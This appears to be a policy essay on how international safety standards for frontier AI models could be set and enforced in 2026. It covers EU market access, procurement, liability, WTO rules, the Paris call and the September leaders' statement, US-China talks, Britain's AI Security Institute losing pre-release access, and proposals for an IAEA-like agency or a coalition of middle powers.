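A government can require foreign companies to meet a standard before they sell in its market. The EU has used this power to impose duties on Californian developers that Congress has never imposed. Companies sometimes apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere, because two versions of a product cost more than one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and it applies only partly to frontier AI. A developer trains a model once, so the tests it runs for European officials are as informative about the model Americans use. Safeguards are easier to vary by region, since a company can turn a filter on for European users and leave it off for Americans.

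Market access can enforce standards only if the market is too valuable for developers to abandon and the regulator can judge the evidence. Europe has such a market, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so its ability to judge that evidence is largely untested. Market access is still the only route that could already lead to a fine for a frontier developer, though it relies on another jurisdiction's law.

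A government can require a standard without a new statute by writing it into its procurement contracts. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement requires members to base technical specifications on international standards where suitable ones exist. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that governments consult developers' safety commitments and verification records when they buy AI. The standard must be precise enough for a contract, and the government must be prepared to go without the product. Britain would find it hard to go without frontier AI. Two government pilots used it to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A ministry could ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate today, but there is no international test of catastrophic capability that it could require.

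In shipping, insurers help enforce private standards, even on ships registered in countries with lax rules. The mutual insurers that cover about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage expect each ship to hold a certificate from an approved classification society, a private body that inspects hulls and machinery. However, owners buy much of this cover because treaties and ports require proof of insurance against oil spills and wrecks. Frontier AI developers face no comparable requirement to insure against catastrophes, and ordinary policies can't cover the worst risks. For now, insurance could do little more than improve how these companies manage everyday failures.

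Courts can use a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In 1928 two American tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm, after missing the weather warning because neither had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A company that ignores a recognised standard therefore gives the claimant a good argument, but following one does not guarantee that the company will win. The claimant must also trace the harm to the model and find a court with authority over the developer. ISO/IEC 42001 would do little to show that a model's safeguards were too weak. No court appears to have decided such a case about a frontier model.

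Trade rules are different because they bind governments. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must normally base its rules on the relevant international standard if there is one. Peru used this requirement in 2002 to defeat a European rule about which fish could be sold as sardines. If a country follows the international standard for a purpose such as safety, its rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that based its AI rules on an international test would therefore have some protection against an American complaint.

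The protection has gaps. The agreement covers goods, but most customers reach frontier models as an online service, where the WTO's language on standards is weaker. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked the members to hear cases since late 2019. The standard must also come from a body open to all WTO members. In 2012, WTO judges refused to treat a "dolphin-safe" tuna standard as international because countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. A test written by three American companies would probably fail for the same reason, and one written by a closed group of government laboratories might too. Even a standard that qualified would protect only countries that chose to regulate, and the trade rules don't require the United States to do so.

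### What governments have agreed

Government testers have come closest to a common method. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name too no longer includes the word "safety". Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report a joint test of AI agents in July 2025 and a February 2026 document on where members agree about automated evaluations.

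Small choices of method can reverse a result. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will usually report failure, while one that allows ten will see at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. Until the laboratories agree on the number of attempts, they can't tell whether they disagree about the model or only the test. The network can settle such questions, but it has no power to obtain a model, decide what score is too dangerous or stop a release.

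Political leaders asked for more in September. On the 21st, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which urges developers to accept mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders back it, representing 21 countries and the EU. The statement does not call for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out.

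Its boldest request is that UN members explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It leaves those thresholds to be negotiated later. President Trump responded at the UN the next day by rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme", according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

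Seven weeks later, France brought companies into a smaller agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) attributes the list of signatories to the Canadian prime minister's office.

| | September statement | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Governments | 21 countries and the EU, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
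| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
| Non-profit groups | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI |
| Notable absences | The United States, China, Britain and France | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

In the Paris call, the companies promise to permit some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The directory could be the most useful part, because customers, insurers and courts need test results they can compare, and each company now publishes its own in its own format.

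The call has no timetable and no sanctions. It also does not appear to define what would require a company to shut down a model, so a developer could sign it and still decide for itself when a problem was serious enough. The testing promise adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already let in outside evaluators. It would have meant more from Google or Meta. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but neither country is listed as a signatory. Japan's Sanae Takaichi said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, whereas Britain's Andy Burnham had told business leaders in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards".

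The signatories do not treat the call as a replacement for law. According to A Haber, they stress in the text that a clear and predictable regulatory framework is needed. As with the White House Accord, the FTC might act against an American signatory for deception, but deception would be hard to prove because the promise is so loosely worded.

China has meanwhile promoted its own forum. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month. With so many forums, a government that dislikes one set of standards can say it prefers to work through another.

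### Washington and Beijing

An international standard will cover most frontier AI only if the United States and China both accept it. The two governments held their first official exchange on AI under the current arrangement in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one includes the term "super intelligence".

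The promise most relevant to safety standards came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said before the leaders met again in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the hotline. Answering those questions would give the two countries a small common standard. It could matter a great deal if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, because Beijing would need a quick way to establish that nobody had ordered an attack.

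Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main result on AI concerned weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement is useful, but it places no duty on a company that sells a model to the public. Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of testing methods, a separate session of the dialogue or a working hotline by early December.

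The two sides also want different things. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Three days before they met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

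### Who could apply a standard if there were one

An agreement between governments is of little use if they can't apply it. The comparative assessment by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh is the broadest attempt to find out how many governments could do so. It covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer. The assessors used public information up to 31 August 2026 to score each country on six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and 130 more detailed ones. A country in one of the top two tiers on an indicator counts as having "relatively stable arrangements".

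| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting standards and keeping them up to date | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

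Standard-setting ties for first place among all 22 indicators, but the score measures only whether a country is equipped to write or adopt AI standards. The assessors looked for national AI standards, recent revisions, plans for future standards, a certification or testing scheme, and participating membership of ISO's AI committee. A country could do well on all five without having a standard for frontier models or a single test for cyberattack or loss of control.

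Sixteen countries have reasonably settled ways of making standards, but only five have settled ways of acting on them, through powers such as licensing, suspension or withdrawal. For a shared test to work, countries would need stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates and enforcing rules across borders, and fewer than 30 per cent have them. The assessment therefore proposes that countries begin with joint evaluations and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results.

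These figures need some caution. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the assessment, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as Western researchers and the British Standards Institution. The assessment relies on published documents, which favours countries that publish more. Its August cut-off also excludes the September statement and everything after it.

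### What happened when Washington restricted Britain's access

Britain's AI Security Institute is in the strongest position of any expert body outside the United States. It is the best-funded government tester in the world, it has close relations with the main developers, and Britain is an American ally. Yet in the autumn of 2026 the institute found that its access to American models depended on decisions made in the United States.

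On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-launch testing of an Anthropic model, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute had still been able to test another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only a week earlier.

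Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. An unnamed US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy covered every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

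On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit describes this as the reversal of an American policy, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan was very confident that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on foreign technology can't assume any arrangement will last.

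The interruption was short, but it came at an important time. Opus 5.5 had been on the market for 20 days when Narayan spoke, so testing could no longer inform its release. The White House seems not to have needed a formal order, since the June export controls on Anthropic had given companies good reason not to treat its requests as optional.

The episode can also be read more hopefully. Washington wanted to look at the models first, a reasonable precaution if a leak could give an enemy hacking tools, and it changed its mind within weeks. American officials also benefit from AISI's work, so they have a reason to continue the arrangement. But Britain regained access by lobbying, and a country with less influence might not have. The Indian Express notes that the tests still depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

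A British law would help only to a limited extent. The clause that the government tabled in October would let ministers test foreign models and penalise developers that refuse. If the United States prohibited an American company from sharing a model that Britain required it to share, the company would have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain. It would almost certainly obey its own government. Britain could then delay the model's British launch, which would protect British users from a faulty product but not from an attacker using the same model in another country.

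### An agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a stronger international arrangement. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need a similar body, and the institution in the September statement would have some of the same functions. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities, and for narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

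The IAEA has two roles that people often confuse. It publishes safety standards for reactors, which in most cases bind an operator only when a national government writes them into law. It also has treaty powers to inspect nuclear material and check that nobody is diverting it to weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their material and admit inspectors, who count, seal and film it. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can refer the country to the Security Council. An AI agency that only published standards would resemble the IAEA in its first role, and would still need national governments to make those standards binding.

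Developers said in 2026 that they might accept a pause if their rivals abroad stopped too and everyone could verify it. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's inspectors, so a stronger, neutral agency might be the only way to verify a pause.

Copying nuclear inspections for AI raises serious objections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the full inspections it imposes on others. For AI, the equivalent exemption would cover the United States and China, where most of the risk lies. Both can also veto action by the UN Security Council. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they treat about eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, but a model's weights fit on a few drives, and a thief can copy them without removing anything. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agency could probably monitor big training runs,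 but it would miss a dangerous model that needed less computing.

Nuclear inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared sites. They learned of it after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments responded by giving the agency wider powers in 1997. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The system was also slow to set up, as the treaty took effect thirteen years after the agency was founded in 1957. An AI agency could still be useful, since inspections have made nuclear cheating harder and slower. But it could not be set up soon enough to govern the models of the next few years, and Trump has rejected the idea outright.

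### A coalition of middle powers

Countries without a leading developer could act sooner by making access to their markets conditional on passing a shared test. They would not need American consent to regulate what companies sell there. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, according to Karadeglija. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board has no legal power, but its members put many of its banking standards into their own law.

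The countries would have to act together, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that passing the test costs a developer $600 million, mostly through delay, and that each country's market brings it $150 million in profit. If only one country requires the test, the developer would lose less by leaving that market. If five countries require it and accept the same result, leaving would forfeit $750 million, so the developer complies. But if each country required its own $600 million test, the developer would leave all five markets. The coalition therefore depends on mutual recognition of test results as much as on size.

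Such a group is also fragile. If one of the five countries waived the test, the remaining markets would be worth $600 million, the same as the cost of complying, and the developer would have no reason to stay. The country that left would get the model first. Every member would be tempted to leave, particularly if its hospitals and banks needed the new model to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. The EU could hold the group together because its market is large and its duties already exist, but Canada or Norway would then be adopting European rules more than helping to write common ones.

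Washington could retaliate with tariffs or cut off access to the models, as it briefly did for every foreign customer of Fable 5 in June. The coalition would have some leverage because the Netherlands, which signed the Paris call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage over a safety test would risk a trade war, and most governments would probably back down first. The test would also do little about open-weight models, which people could still download.

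A modest version looks achievable. The six governments in the Paris call could agree on one test protocol, let AISI or another institute run it, and accept the result in procurement before making it a condition of sale. Developers that have already promised independent testing would find it awkward to refuse. The coalition would learn whether the test worked before anyone had to withdraw a product, and would have a standard ready that a larger market could adopt.

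The next obvious occasion is the AI summit that Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in June 2027. Earlier summits produced declarations and company pledges, including the Seoul commitments of 2024, but no binding treaty. But the Geneva summit falls five months before the G20 meeting at which Burnham hopes for an agreement. Technical experts could settle a test protocol and a definition of an incident in Geneva, and leaders could endorse them at the G20, where the United States and China will both have a seat.
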